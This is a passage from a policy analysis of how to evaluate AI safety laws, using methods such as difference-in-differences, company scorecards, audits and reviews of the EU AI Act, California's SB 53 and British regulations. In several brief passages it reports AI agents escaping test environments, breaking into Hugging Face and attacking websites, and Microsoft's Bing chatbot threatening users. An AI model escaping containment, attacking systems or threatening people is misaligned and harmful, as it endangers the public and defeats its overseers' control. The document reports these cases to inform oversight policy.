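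US regulators used this method for a rule on training new truck and bus drivers. According to Aiken and Brumbaugh, the regulators could estimate how much training would save on fuel and repairs but had no good data on its effect on safety. They calculated that the rule would break even if it reduced crashes by 3.61 per cent. A legislator can sensibly judge whether training is likely to achieve that, because crashes are common and the number that occur without the rule is well known.

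Critics object that, for a rule against AI catastrophes, the method only moves the dispute to the base rate. Supporters of the rule can choose 5 per cent and opponents 0.5 per cent, and the analysis will confirm what each side already believed. A risk model might not settle the dispute. If a model put the base rate at 5 per cent with Rasmussen's tenfold uncertainty in each direction, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.5 to 50 per cent, and the reduction in risk required of the rule could be anywhere from 1 to 100 per cent.

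A risk calculation can help when experts disagree, because it shows which disagreements affect the decision. Suppose both sides accept that a rule would halve the risk, and the calculation shows that the rule is worth its cost if the base rate is above 1 per cent. If one expert estimates the base rate at 3 per cent and another at 20, the rule is worth its cost on either estimate, and a legislature need not spend years reconciling them. If the estimates are 0.3 and 3 per cent, better evidence about the base rate could change the decision and is worth paying for. The calculation can also show that two people agree about the base rate but disagree about the damage, which calls for different evidence.

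This reply is convincing as long as the cost is known. Aiken and Brumbaugh give the example of safety management systems, which require airlines and transit agencies to look for hazards and deal with any they find. Regulators could not work out the full cost in advance because it depended on what the airlines and agencies would find and do. The cost of the frontier AI laws is uncertain for the same reason. Writing and publishing a safety framework is cheap, but following it might mean delaying a valuable model for months. If the hypothetical rule also caused delays that cost $400 million a year, its total cost would be $500 million, and at a base rate of 5 per cent it would have to reduce the risk by 50 per cent instead of 10. A reviewer should therefore ask companies what they spent or lost on precautions they took because of the law, including delayed releases, and check those figures as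 carefully as the benefits, since companies have an interest in overstating their costs.

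## Comparing firms, places and periods

Break-even analysis cannot show whether a rule has reduced a risk. When evaluators cannot run an experiment, they usually compare the firms or places a rule covers with their own past, or with others it doesn't cover. Catastrophes are too rare to compare, so an evaluator of an AI safety law would mostly have to compare what companies do.

### Estimating an effect without an experiment

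Imagine a law that requires large AI developers to publish safety tests with every new model. Before the law, 50 per cent of their releases came with published tests, and afterwards 80 per cent do. A before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole 30-percentage-point rise to the law. The World Bank's *Evaluating Regulatory Reforms Using the Synthetic Control Method* warns that other changes in the economy distort such comparisons. For example, customers might have started to demand the tests anyway.

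A difference-in-differences estimate subtracts the change in a comparison group. If smaller developers outside the law went from 30 to 45 per cent over the same period, the estimated effect is

(80 − 50) − (45 − 30) = 15 percentage points

The two groups can start at different levels, but the evaluator has to assume that both would have changed by the same amount without the law. This assumption, called parallel trends, is more believable if the groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years, though that doesn't prove it.

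The rule must also leave the comparison group unaffected. Lutter (2013), in *Regulatory policy*, describes a study by Michael Greenstone of American counties that failed to meet air-quality standards and therefore faced stricter regulation. Over 15 years, polluting industries in those counties lost about $75 billion of output relative to other counties. Some of that output may have moved to the other counties. If a firm shifts $10 million of production from a strict county to a lenient one, the difference between the two grows by $20 million, even though the country has lost no output. With AI, the comparison could instead understate the law's effect if small developers copy the large ones.

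Evaluators can also compare firms just above and just below a legal threshold, a method called regression discontinuity. If a safety rule applies to factories with 50 or more workers, factories with 50 to 54 workers probably resemble those with 45 to 49 in most other ways. The method needs many firms near the threshold, and it fails if firms choose which side they are on, for example by not hiring a fiftieth worker. The result applies only to firms of about that size.

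When a rule covers a whole country, evaluators sometimes compare that country with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries chosen so that the mix's past figures closely match the country's own. This is better than using one neighbour for comparison, but it still requires enough countries without the rule.

### The five road-safety rules

Lutter looked for US federal rules whose costs and benefits someone had estimated after they took effect. The benefits had to be measured in terms of people's welfare, such as injuries avoided. He began with the studies cited in government reports to Congress, then searched the economics literature and agency websites and asked federal economists. Only five rules met his standard, all from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). They covered bumpers, airbags, high-mounted brake lamps, head restraints in light trucks, and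 occupant crash protection.

Earlier surveys gave the impression that there were many more. Lutter found that many of the studies behind one survey, which appeared to compare benefit-cost ratios for 61 rules, had no retrospective estimate of benefits. Studies of pesticide bans, for instance, usually estimated the extra cost per acre, which doesn't measure effects on health.

Unlike most rules, the five road-safety rules had a good control group, because new cars with the required feature shared the roads with older, nearly identical cars without it. To evaluate the brake lamps, NHTSA compared cars from model years 1986 to 1989, which all had them, with cars from 1982 to 1985, which mostly did not. For each group it calculated the ratio of rear impacts to other crashes and adjusted for the age of the cars. It used a ratio so that a group would not look more dangerous just because it was driven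 more miles.

Before the rule, randomized trials had led NHTSA to expect a reduction of 33 per cent, but the retrospective study found less than 5 per cent. NHTSA had also underestimated the cost, though the benefits still greatly exceeded it. The lamps may have caught drivers' attention more when few cars had them than once they were common. The OECD's *Retrospective evaluation of chemical regulations* describes forecasts of a rule's effects as hypotheses, and this one proved wrong even though it came from randomized trials. A trial of an AI safeguard could similarly mislead if attackers learn to get around the safeguard once every company uses it.

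The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rarely has such a control group, because many sources pollute the same air. In a retrospective study of the Clean Air Act, the EPA put the benefits over 20 years at about $22 trillion and the costs at $523 billion. The benefit estimate depended on a scenario in which, without the act, six American metropolitan areas would have had worse air than Bombay. Lutter considers that scenario dubious. HSE similarly admitted that nobody would expect all asbestos precautions to stop at once.

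### Why AI is a harder case

Evaluating AI laws is closer to the EPA's situation than to NHTSA's, because few companies build frontier models. Even a perfect match between which developers a law covers and which ones comply could be a coincidence. Suppose a law covers three of six developers, and only those three publish a safety framework. If exactly three of the six were going to publish anyway, they could be any of 20 possible groups, so this match would arise by chance 5 per cent of the time. If the law covered two of four developers, and exactly two were going to publish anyway, it would arise 17 per cent of the time.

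Comparing states is even less promising, because companies sell the same models in all of them.

Companies may also adapt before a law takes effect. Suppose 40 per cent of developers carry out a test two years before the law takes effect, 70 per cent just before and 80 per cent afterwards. An evaluator who uses the 70 per cent baseline will credit the law with an increase of ten percentage points. Using the 40 per cent baseline gives an increase of 40 points, but that includes the effects of anything else that happened in those two years. For the AI laws, even two years might be too short, because developers were already publishing safety frameworks after a summit in Seoul in 2024.

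After AI agents attacked businesses and government websites in 2026, the heads of leading AI companies committed to evaluations by independent auditors, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Someone comparing the periods before and after the Illinois law, whose audits begin in 2028, could therefore credit it with audits that companies had already promised. A comparison with developers the law doesn't cover might not help much, because the incidents probably most influenced the companies whose agents were involved.

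### Using the start dates and the revenue threshold

The laws' different start dates are most useful for comparing duties within the same companies. An evaluator could compare how often companies publish the risk-assessment summaries that California requires with how often they publish information that no law requires. A general move towards openness should increase both, so the evaluator would subtract the rise in voluntary disclosure from the rise in required summaries. If the share of releases with the required summaries rose from 60 to 95 per cent, while the share with some voluntary disclosure rose from 40 to 45 per cent, the estimated effect would be 30 percentage points.

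Reporting times could also be compared before and after January 2027, when New York and Illinois will start requiring most incident reports within 72 hours, instead of the 15 days California allows. If companies typically took 12 days throughout 2026 and then suddenly took three, the law would be the obvious explanation. A gradual fall beginning in August 2026 would instead suggest that the incidents were the cause. But there may be too few reportable incidents to measure a change, and faster reporting is only a small part of safety.

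A regression discontinuity at SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold would probably have too few companies to compare. The law covers only companies that train frontier models, and training one is so expensive that few companies with revenue near $500 million are likely to have done it.

A more practical approach would be to follow a company as it grows past the threshold. If it had published a full framework years earlier, the law probably added little to its public commitments, but if it published one within weeks of crossing the threshold, the law probably made a difference. Growth also brings more lawyers and more demanding customers, who could prompt a company to publish too, but they are unlikely to arrive all at once.

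Even a clear result would apply mainly to the smallest companies subject to the full duties. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that revenue and computing power are imperfect proxies for a model's capabilities, although easier to administer than a direct measure. The developers most able to cause a catastrophe may be far above the threshold and may respond to the law quite differently.

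### Scoring companies against their promises

Researchers can check whether companies keep their safety commitments before any catastrophe occurs. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from those commitments. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

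A zero meant that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence by the end of 2024. A company with good security could therefore score zero if it had good reasons not to describe it. Companies that signed earlier tended to score higher, but this doesn't show that signing made them more careful, because careful companies may have been more willing to sign. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did to meet each commitment, partly to clarify whether the commitments changed what they did.

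Safety frameworks leave companies a lot of discretion. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The standard was demanding, but a framework that matched the best of the 12 on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, so an outsider cannot tell whether the company has kept its commitment. The scores cover only the documents, and a company's practice may be better or worse than its framework.

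The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers conduct more broadly. Seven experts graded nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators, including test results, policies and the companies' own survey answers. The institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and the experts chose their own weights, so the grades are informed judgements. But the institute publishes the index repeatedly, so readers can compare grades over time. The previous edition, announced in Cumming (2025), *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, came out a month before SB 53 took effect. The new edition uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face.

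| Company | Grade in December 2025 | Grade in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| xAI | D | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− |
| DeepSeek | D | F |

These grades can illustrate a difference-in-differences estimate. Suppose an evaluator treats the five American companies as covered by SB 53 and the three Chinese ones as outside it, although coverage depends on computing power and revenue. On the index's scale, a C is worth 2.0 points, a D 1.0 and an F 0. The American average fell by 0.20 points and the Chinese average by 0.43, so the law appears to have improved grades by 0.23 points. Leaving out just one company, DeepSeek, reverses the sign of the estimate, to −0.05. The institute also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, so some grades may have fallen because the experts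 had more to criticize.

Developers can raise their compliance rate by promising less. Suppose a developer promises ten tests and runs eight, for a compliance rate of 80 per cent. If it then rewrites its framework to promise six tests and runs all six, its rate rises to 100 per cent even though it does less testing. SB 53 may encourage this because it penalizes large developers for departing from their own frameworks.

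Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through successive versions of developers' frameworks and found that 75 per cent of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. For 64 per cent of the material changes, the company's own account of the revision did not state both what had changed and in which direction. The figure was 30 per cent when the account only had to mention the type of commitment affected. Companies were more likely to omit weakenings than improvements from these accounts.

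Zhu describes the changes but does not estimate what caused them. A language model did the first round of coding, and only Zhu checked it by hand. Still, the findings suggest that, as a precaution, reviewers should score companies against a fixed list of practices as well as their current promises. California law requires a developer to justify a material change within 30 days. Zhu argues that it should also require a list of every commitment that changed.

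### What auditors can add

Outsiders cannot tell from public documents alone whether a company has done what it claims. Brundage and colleagues propose audits in which independent experts check those claims using confidential information, such as training records and interviews with staff. Auditors could also examine models that a company uses only internally. They could record whether each precaution began before or after the law, which would be one of the most useful facts for a reviewer.

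Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance that an audit can provide. Auditors rely more on what the company tells them at the lower levels, and could rule out significant deception by the company at the highest. Current practice reaches only the first level, and the top two are not yet feasible. The first audits under the Illinois law may therefore leave considerable doubt.

Auditors who depend on a company for their next contract also have a reason to judge it leniently. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind two new laws on AI auditors, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators worry about whether companies will let them back in. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compared the problem to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted.

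An auditor's fear of losing a contract can make an audit almost useless as evidence. Suppose an auditor gives a clean report to 95 per cent of companies that comply with the law and 20 per cent of those that break it. A clean report then has a likelihood ratio of 4.75 and raises a reviewer's confidence that the company complies from 50 to 83 per cent. If fear of losing the contract leads the auditor to pass 80 per cent of companies that break the law, the ratio falls to 1.19 and confidence rises to only 54 per cent.

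Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really above it. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan had auditors assigned to a random group of factories and paid from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. The assigned auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less. Since the researchers changed several things together, the experiment does not show how much of the improvement was due to the method of payment.

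Siegel-Singh proposes a similar fund for AI, to which companies and governments would contribute, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. Brundage and colleagues also discuss payment by insurers or through an industry levy, but think the evidence is too limited to recommend one model. A central fund would not be enough if companies could still choose which auditors get access, because an auditor with a guaranteed fee may still soften a report to keep access to the next model. A regulator might therefore have to assign the auditors and guarantee their access as well.

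### Scoring the text of laws

Some studies score governments instead of companies. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares the AI policies of seven countries and the European Union. It assesses each government's laws, institutions, funding and guidance together, because comparing only the best-known laws could miss important differences. It cites the provision that supports each score.

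Prabhakar and colleagues say they judge policies as written and do not estimate enforcement or outcomes. Two countries with identical laws could get similar marks even if one had 50 inspectors willing to impose fines and the other had none. Such scores can help an evaluator describe the rule being studied, for example as strict or weak, but the evaluator still needs a separate measure of conduct or harm to find out whether strict laws work better.

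### The millennium bug

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits and could mistake 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent years fixing them, at a worldwide cost often estimated at $300 billion to $600 billion. When only scattered failures occurred on 1 January 2000, many people concluded that the money had been wasted.

That conclusion can be checked because countries and firms prepared to very different degrees. Italy and Russia did far less than the United States and also had few serious problems. The economist John Quiggin noted that many American schools and small businesses did little and also came through well. If every country had needed to find and fix nearly all its own faults, the less prepared ones should have had far more trouble. This is good evidence that some of the extra spending in the better-prepared countries achieved little.

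However, it is weak evidence that the whole effort was unnecessary, because the less prepared countries used many of the same programs, which suppliers had corrected for customers everywhere. Suppose a careful country and a careless one each have 100 dangerous faults, and foreign suppliers fix 80 of them in both. The careful country fixes 18 of the remaining 20 and the careless one fixes five, leaving two faults in the first and 15 in the second. Comparing the countries shows the benefit of the careful one's extra work, 13 fewer faults, but not the benefit of the 80 corrections that both received. A comparison of states with and without AI laws could miss shared benefits in the same way.

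Some of the faults were real. In 1997 a food shop in Michigan sued the supplier of its tills because the tills crashed when customers used cards that expired in 2000. In Sheffield, England, an uncorrected date fault gave more than 150 pregnant women the wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. These cases do not show that society would have broken down without the repairs. For less important systems, waiting for a failure and then repairing it might have been cheaper, as Quiggin argued.

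### Investigations after a disaster

A disaster makes people more likely to think that regulators did too little. *Economic analysis, risk regulation, and the dynamics of policy regret* (Bennear, 2017) uses "policy regret" for the belief, after a crisis, that decision-makers should have recognized the danger and acted sooner. After Hurricane Katrina, for example, a commission found that engineers had designed the New Orleans levees for "standard" hurricanes, not the most severe storms.

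After an incident, investigators can often establish which precaution failed and whether any rule required it, which is much more than a reviewer can learn from a period without incidents. But knowing the outcome affects people's judgement of what was foreseeable. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should have paid for a precaution against flooding. Of those asked to decide before any flood, 24 per cent favoured the precaution. Of those told that a flood had happened, 57 per cent thought the city had been negligent to go without it.

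Investigators can reduce this bias by relying on estimates made before the disaster. Criticism of the New Orleans levees, for example, does not depend on hindsight alone, because it can draw on the forecasts for Hurricane Ivan the year before Katrina. The risk assessments that AI companies now publish could provide similar evidence if somebody keeps the old versions. Zhu reports that Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework lists the changes in four versions, but that the company has removed the three earlier texts from its portal.

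Another mistake is to examine only the place where the disaster happened. Suppose investigators find five overdue repairs at a factory that exploded. The overdue repairs are an important clue if only 2 per cent of factories that never exploded have as many, but they explain very little if 90 per cent do. When AI agents escape from a test, investigators should also look at similar tests in which the agents stayed inside.

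After a disaster, it is also unclear how much the estimate of the risk should change. In a 2014 talk, *Economic Analysis and Policy Regret*, Bennear (2014) summed up the question as "Bad Draw? New World?" and warned that it can take time to tell which. Suppose experts are 90 per cent confident that a catastrophe happens once in 100 years on average, and give a 10 per cent chance to once in ten years. If a catastrophe occurs within five years, the probability of the higher rate rises to 47 per cent. Bad luck is still slightly more likely to be the explanation, but the danger now looks much greater than before.

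Bennear advises governments in such cases to "deflect and reflect", by relieving the political pressure with symbolic measures, or with ones they would have taken anyway, and collecting data before committing to a policy that may be inappropriate. But waiting can be dangerous. If the higher rate is correct, the chance of another catastrophe within two years is 18 per cent, compared with 2 per cent at the lower rate. A legislature could instead pass a temporary rule at once and require companies to collect the data needed to decide whether to keep it.

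## What fixed-term reviews do in practice

When a legislature promises to review a rule by a set date, it depends on someone collecting useful evidence before then. The European Union has published one such review of its AI Act, and British regulators routinely review their safety rules.

### The first review of the EU AI Act

Article 112(1) of the act requires the European Commission to check once a year whether it needs to change the list of banned practices, such as most emotion recognition at work, or the list of high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, which the act allows under conditions. This review does not cover the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission published the first review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), on 20 May 2026.

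The Commission asked member states for their views in May and June 2025, then held a public consultation that drew 547 responses. It also analysed 3,791 incidents from an OECD database that uses AI to collect reports of harms and near harms, mainly from the news media. The incidents dated from January 2024 to May 2025, so even the newest were almost a year old when the review appeared.

Most participating member states saw no need to change the list of bans, and many felt the same about the high-risk uses. Their main reason was that nobody had experience with the rules yet. The bans had applied only since February 2025, authorities could not enforce them until August 2026, and the high-risk rules did not yet apply.

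Slightly more than 10 per cent of respondents to the consultation proposed new bans, and about 20 per cent proposed additions to the high-risk list. These figures are hard to interpret because the Commission counted everyone who did not comment on a list as satisfied with it. For example, if only 100 of the 547 respondents had commented on the bans and 60 of them had wanted more, the Commission would have put support for new bans at 11 per cent.

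Almost half of the incidents fell outside the act or under other EU laws, such as those on copyright and privacy. About a tenth involved products such as medical devices and self-driving cars, which have their own section of the act. The Commission set both groups aside, along with hypothetical incidents and unlabelled deepfakes, which the act's transparency rules should cover. It looked more closely at the remaining 30 per cent, or roughly 1,100 incidents. The shares are approximate because the database's summaries were often too short to classify incidents exactly.

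The review identified one clear gap. The Commission concluded that the act's existing bans did not cover software that makes fake nude pictures of real people or software that generates sexual images of children. The act bans AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities in harmful ways, but neither kind of software manipulates the victim.

Otherwise, the Commission mostly either found that existing law probably applied or promised more monitoring. It considered a fuller evaluation of the bans premature until they had applied for at least a year. They had applied for more than 15 months by publication, but the Commission's evidence came from the first six.

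The EU has since acted on the gap. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a law amending the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026. It bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December. The review probably contributed little to this change, because the Commission had proposed the Omnibus six months earlier and negotiations were already under way. The same incidents may have influenced both the review and the law.

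### Which harms the Commission could find

A database of news reports is good for finding sudden harms with an identifiable victim and an obvious link to AI, such as sexual deepfakes and scams in which a fake relative asks for money.

The Commission decided that AI for independent study was mostly not high-risk, partly because it had found limited evidence of serious harm and no incidents. But slow harms, such as a student learning less than she would have without a chatbot, seldom make the news. Researchers in the Turkish chatbot trial detected such a loss only because they had a control group. That loss may not be serious enough for the high-risk list, but counting incidents could not have revealed it.

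One member state and some respondents warned the Commission about slow harms from therapy chatbots or AI companions, and others mentioned addictive design. But the Commission can add a use to the high-risk list only if it finds that the use is at least as risky as those already there. It had no measurements of these harms to compare, and promised to collect more evidence.

Several respondents asked for a ban on emotion recognition in sensitive settings such as migration, where the EU's AI Act classes it as high-risk. The European Commission saw no immediate need for a ban, citing a lack of evidence that the high-risk rules were insufficient. Those rules had not yet taken effect, so nobody could have shown whether they were sufficient.

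Dropping hypothetical incidents may also have removed near misses. The Commission wanted cases in which damage had occurred or was reasonably likely, which could include some near misses. But it defined hypothetical incidents as risks that had caused no harm by the time of the report, which describes most near misses.

One member state suggested considering a ban on AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware. The Commission replied that existing EU law seemed to cover the risk, and marked the idea for monitoring. About a year later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The suggested ban might not have applied to these agents, since OpenAI did not intend them to attack anyone outside the test. One of the laws the Commission cited makes hacking a crime, but it does not specify how developers should contain their agents.

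### The later European reviews

Article 112 also requires several other evaluations. The European Commission's *Article 112* page gave these dates in April 2026, before the Omnibus took effect.

| Due date | Subject |
|---|---|
| Every year | Lists of banned practices and high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2028, then every four years | New high-risk areas, transparency duties, supervision and governance |
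| 2 August 2028 | Powers and resources of the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator |
| 2 August 2028, then every three years | Voluntary codes of conduct |
| 2 August 2029, then every four years | The whole act |
| 2 August 2031 | Enforcement |

Paragraph 4 singles out four matters for the 2028 report on high-risk areas and governance: the resources of national authorities, the penalties imposed by member states, technical standards, and the number of companies entering the market. None of the four is a measure of harm. A rise in fines could mean that companies are breaking the rules more often or that authorities are catching more of them. The information is still useful, because a reviewer who finds that an authority has no engineers and has never fined anyone should hesitate to credit it for a lack of reported incidents.

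The article does require the Commission to consider the effects of AI on health, safety and fundamental rights when it proposes amendments. The AI Office must also develop a method for evaluating levels of risk, but only to decide which systems belong on the lists of banned practices, high-risk uses and transparency duties. The article does not require a similar method for the systemic risks of general-purpose models. The duties to reduce those risks are first due for evaluation in August 2029, along with the rest of the act, four years after they began to apply.

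Reviewers will have less experience to draw on because the Omnibus postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. A report due on 2 August 2028 would therefore cover eight months of the duties for listed uses, instead of two years, and none of the duties for regulated products. The next annual assessment of the lists is due in 2026, when authorities will have had only a few months to enforce the bans.

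### California's annual reports

SB 53 contains no sunset clause and does not require anyone to evaluate whether it reduces risk. According to AGORA's text of the act, three state bodies must report every year, starting around 1 January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services will summarize critical safety incidents, and the Attorney General whistleblower reports. The Department of Technology will recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer.

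The whistleblower reports may provide the earliest warnings. Employees responsible for managing these risks can report to the Attorney General if they have reasonable cause to believe that their company poses a specific and substantial danger to the public, even if nobody has been hurt. An engineer could use this route if the company's lawyers have decided that an event was not a critical safety incident. As with near misses, the number of reports will be a poor measure of danger.

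The summaries must be anonymized and must omit trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety or a developer's cybersecurity. An outside evaluator who learns only how many incidents there were cannot tell which precautions failed. The underlying reports are exempt from California's public records law, but officials may share them with the legislature, the governor or other state agencies. An evaluator appointed by any of these bodies could therefore learn much more than an independent researcher.

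Developers may redact the documents they publish, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years. A company could therefore lawfully delete its unredacted documents from 2026 before a reviewer started work in 2032. Those documents would be the best available record of what companies did when the law began.

### Britain's five-year reviews

Under a 2015 act, most new British regulations on business must contain a duty to review them within five years. The reviewer must state the regulations' objectives and assess how far those objectives have been achieved, whether they remain appropriate, and whether less onerous rules could achieve them. The act does not require the reviewer to ask whether stricter rules would work better.

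The Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) regulations apply to sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances. HSE's *Control Of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH)* explains that the authorities must inspect these sites and stop any operation whose safety measures are seriously deficient. Major accidents at these sites are too rare for a five-year count to be informative. An explosion at Flixborough in 1974 killed 28 people, and no accident at a British chemical plant has killed as many since.

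For the five-year review of the 2015 regulations, HSE surveyed site operators and the emergency planners and responders who help test plans for accidents. The questionnaire, HSE's *COMAH 2015 post-implementation review (PIR)*, took 10 to 15 minutes. People who work with the regulations every day know how the rules have changed procedures and what it costs to comply, but they cannot report which explosions the rules prevented. Operators also have an incentive to overstate the burden.

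HSE had been more ambitious in evaluating the previous version of the regulations, from 1999. A study published by HSE (2005) set out to evaluate their impact. The evaluation plans included a survey of operators of newly covered sites and of comparison sites, conducted by an outside contractor so that people would speak freely. Such a survey can show whether the regulations changed how companies manage hazards, though it relies on what companies report.

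Regular performance data would give reviewers more evidence than a single survey. The COMAH Strategic Forum's *Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH) Performance Report 2016/17* summarizes how well sites were meeting the regulations. Its data begin in April 2016, ten months after the regulations took effect, so a reviewer could use them to follow later trends but not to determine what the regulations had changed.

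HSE's review of the 2015 safety regulations for offshore oil and gas shows how little new evidence a review may need. The regulations implemented an EU directive adopted after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations* (Burger, 2019) organized the evidence around the questions that the law requires. HSE relied on a European Commission report about member states' experience to avoid potentially costly research. It also examined, in a cost annex, how accurate the original estimates of transition costs had been. HSE recommended keeping the regulations.

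That recommendation may well have been right, but the costs were much easier to check than the benefits, because firms can report what they spent on the transition but not how many blowouts they avoided. Transition costs also matter little when deciding whether to keep a rule, since repealing it will not recover them. The relevant comparison is between the costs and benefits of keeping the rule from now on.

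Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee also provides an outside check on the quality of reviews. In May 2024 it rated a review of English regulations on serious environmental damage as not fit for purpose, whereas it had passed HSE's second asbestos review. A failed rating is a warning to legislators not to rely on the review, but it does not change the regulations.

The OECD's *Regulating for effectiveness* reports that member countries are better at assessing rules in advance than at evaluating them afterwards. Fewer than half require policymakers to choose indicators of progress towards a rule's immediate goals, and only about a quarter require indicators for long-term goals. Just under half report that an evaluation has led to a tangible improvement.

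A British review of compulsory microchipping for dogs, one of the OECD's examples, found that more lost dogs were getting home and that local authorities were saving money, but it found no evidence that the rule had reduced cruelty or improved public safety. Even for an ordinary rule, a review may be able to assess only some of its objectives.

### What happens if nobody acts

When the evidence is weak, the outcome may depend mostly on what the law says will happen if legislators do nothing.

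| Design | If the legislature does nothing | Who has to persuade it |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The rule lapses | Supporters of the rule |
| Review duty | The rule continues | Anyone who wants to change or repeal it |
| Review triggered by an event | The rule continues, and nobody reviews it until the event occurs | Anyone who wants to change it after the event |

In the hypothetical case, five years without a catastrophe raise a reviewer's confidence that the rule works from 50 to 53 per cent. On the same evidence, a legislature that acts only when it is at least 75 per cent confident would let the rule lapse under a sunset clause but keep it under a review duty.

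A rule can also lapse for reasons unrelated to evidence. The US Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which required chemical plants to guard against attacks and theft, lapsed in July 2023 because Congress had not extended them. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend them, but one senator blocked quick passage.

A sunset clause forces legislators to decide whether to renew a rule, whereas they can ignore a review. It also gives a regulator that wants to keep the rule a strong reason to collect evidence. But a company that dislikes the rule may be reluctant to volunteer data showing that it works, if staying silent helps the rule lapse.

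A review after an event has something specific to investigate. In 2021 a fire at a hostel in Latvia killed nine people. According to the OECD, a working group found that owners could refuse entry to fire inspectors. Amendments passed the next year allow officials to close a building if they are prevented from inspecting it three times in a row. A scheduled review might have missed the problem, especially if it relied on the results of completed inspections.

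California's recommendations also came from a review prompted by events. The Hugging Face attack was one of dozens of incidents in which models escaped from test environments. According to Random Lengths News, Governor Newsom ordered the review and published the recommendations two months later, on 18 November 2026. Under the recommendations, the state, instead of the companies, would set minimum safety standards, and independent experts would test models during training, development and deployment. Developers would need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

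The Californian review was much faster than the European one and finished six weeks before the first annual reports under SB 53 were due. But SB 53 did not require the review, and another governor might not have ordered one. A review prompted by escaped agents may also focus on containment and give less attention to dangers that have not produced an incident, such as help with biological weapons.

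A law could define in advance what triggers a review. Waiting for a catastrophe would be a poor test of the hypothetical rule, because it would start a review within five years 22 per cent of the time if the rule did nothing and 12 per cent of the time if it worked. Precursors would make a better trigger. The earlier example assumed an average of four a year if the rule does nothing and two a year if it works. A law that required a review after any year with five or more precursors would start one within five years 90 per cent of the time if the rule did nothing and 24 per cent of the time if it worked.

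### Who should have to prove what

The choice of default is closely related to a dispute about how much evidence governments need before they regulate AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes several people who favour a high standard. One is Governor Newsom, who said that regulation must rest on empirical evidence when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill, in 2024.

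The case for a high standard starts with the fact that strict rules impose real burdens, while their benefits may depend on probabilities that nobody can check. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the risk from human-level AI are meaningless because there are no past data to calibrate them. People can also imagine more dangers than any government could regulate, so regulators need a way to separate serious risks from speculation. The investor Martin Casado proposes waiting until we understand AI's marginal risk, which is the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. The 2025 biology trial gives this view some support, because AI helped the novices much less than most experts had predicted.

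A rule based on speculation can become impossible to repeal. Its supporters can cite years without a disaster as proof that it works, and if a disaster does happen, they can argue that the rule should be stricter. Opponents may reasonably ask what result would persuade supporters to give it up.

Casper and colleagues reply that companies control much of the evidence and have little reason to share the unflattering parts. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft never published a report on the causes. Other harms are missing from the evidence because they are hard to measure or have no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986. At 95 per cent confidence, nine successes rule out only failure rates above 28 per cent.

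Calls for more evidence can also be a delaying tactic. Casper and colleagues quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The US Surgeon General had concluded a year earlier that smoking causes lung cancer in men.

The tobacco case shows that an industry can exploit demands for proof, but Congress already had strong evidence by then, and nobody has comparable evidence about AI catastrophes. People can also easily recall dangers that turned out to be real and forget those that did not, such as the lunar microbes. The better argument is that if a government can learn about a risk only by making companies disclose it, demanding proof before requiring disclosure means that it may never learn.

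That argument supports rules on reporting, testing and researcher access. It is much less persuasive for burdensome restrictions, such as a cap on recursive self-improvement, which need other evidence that the danger is large enough to justify them.

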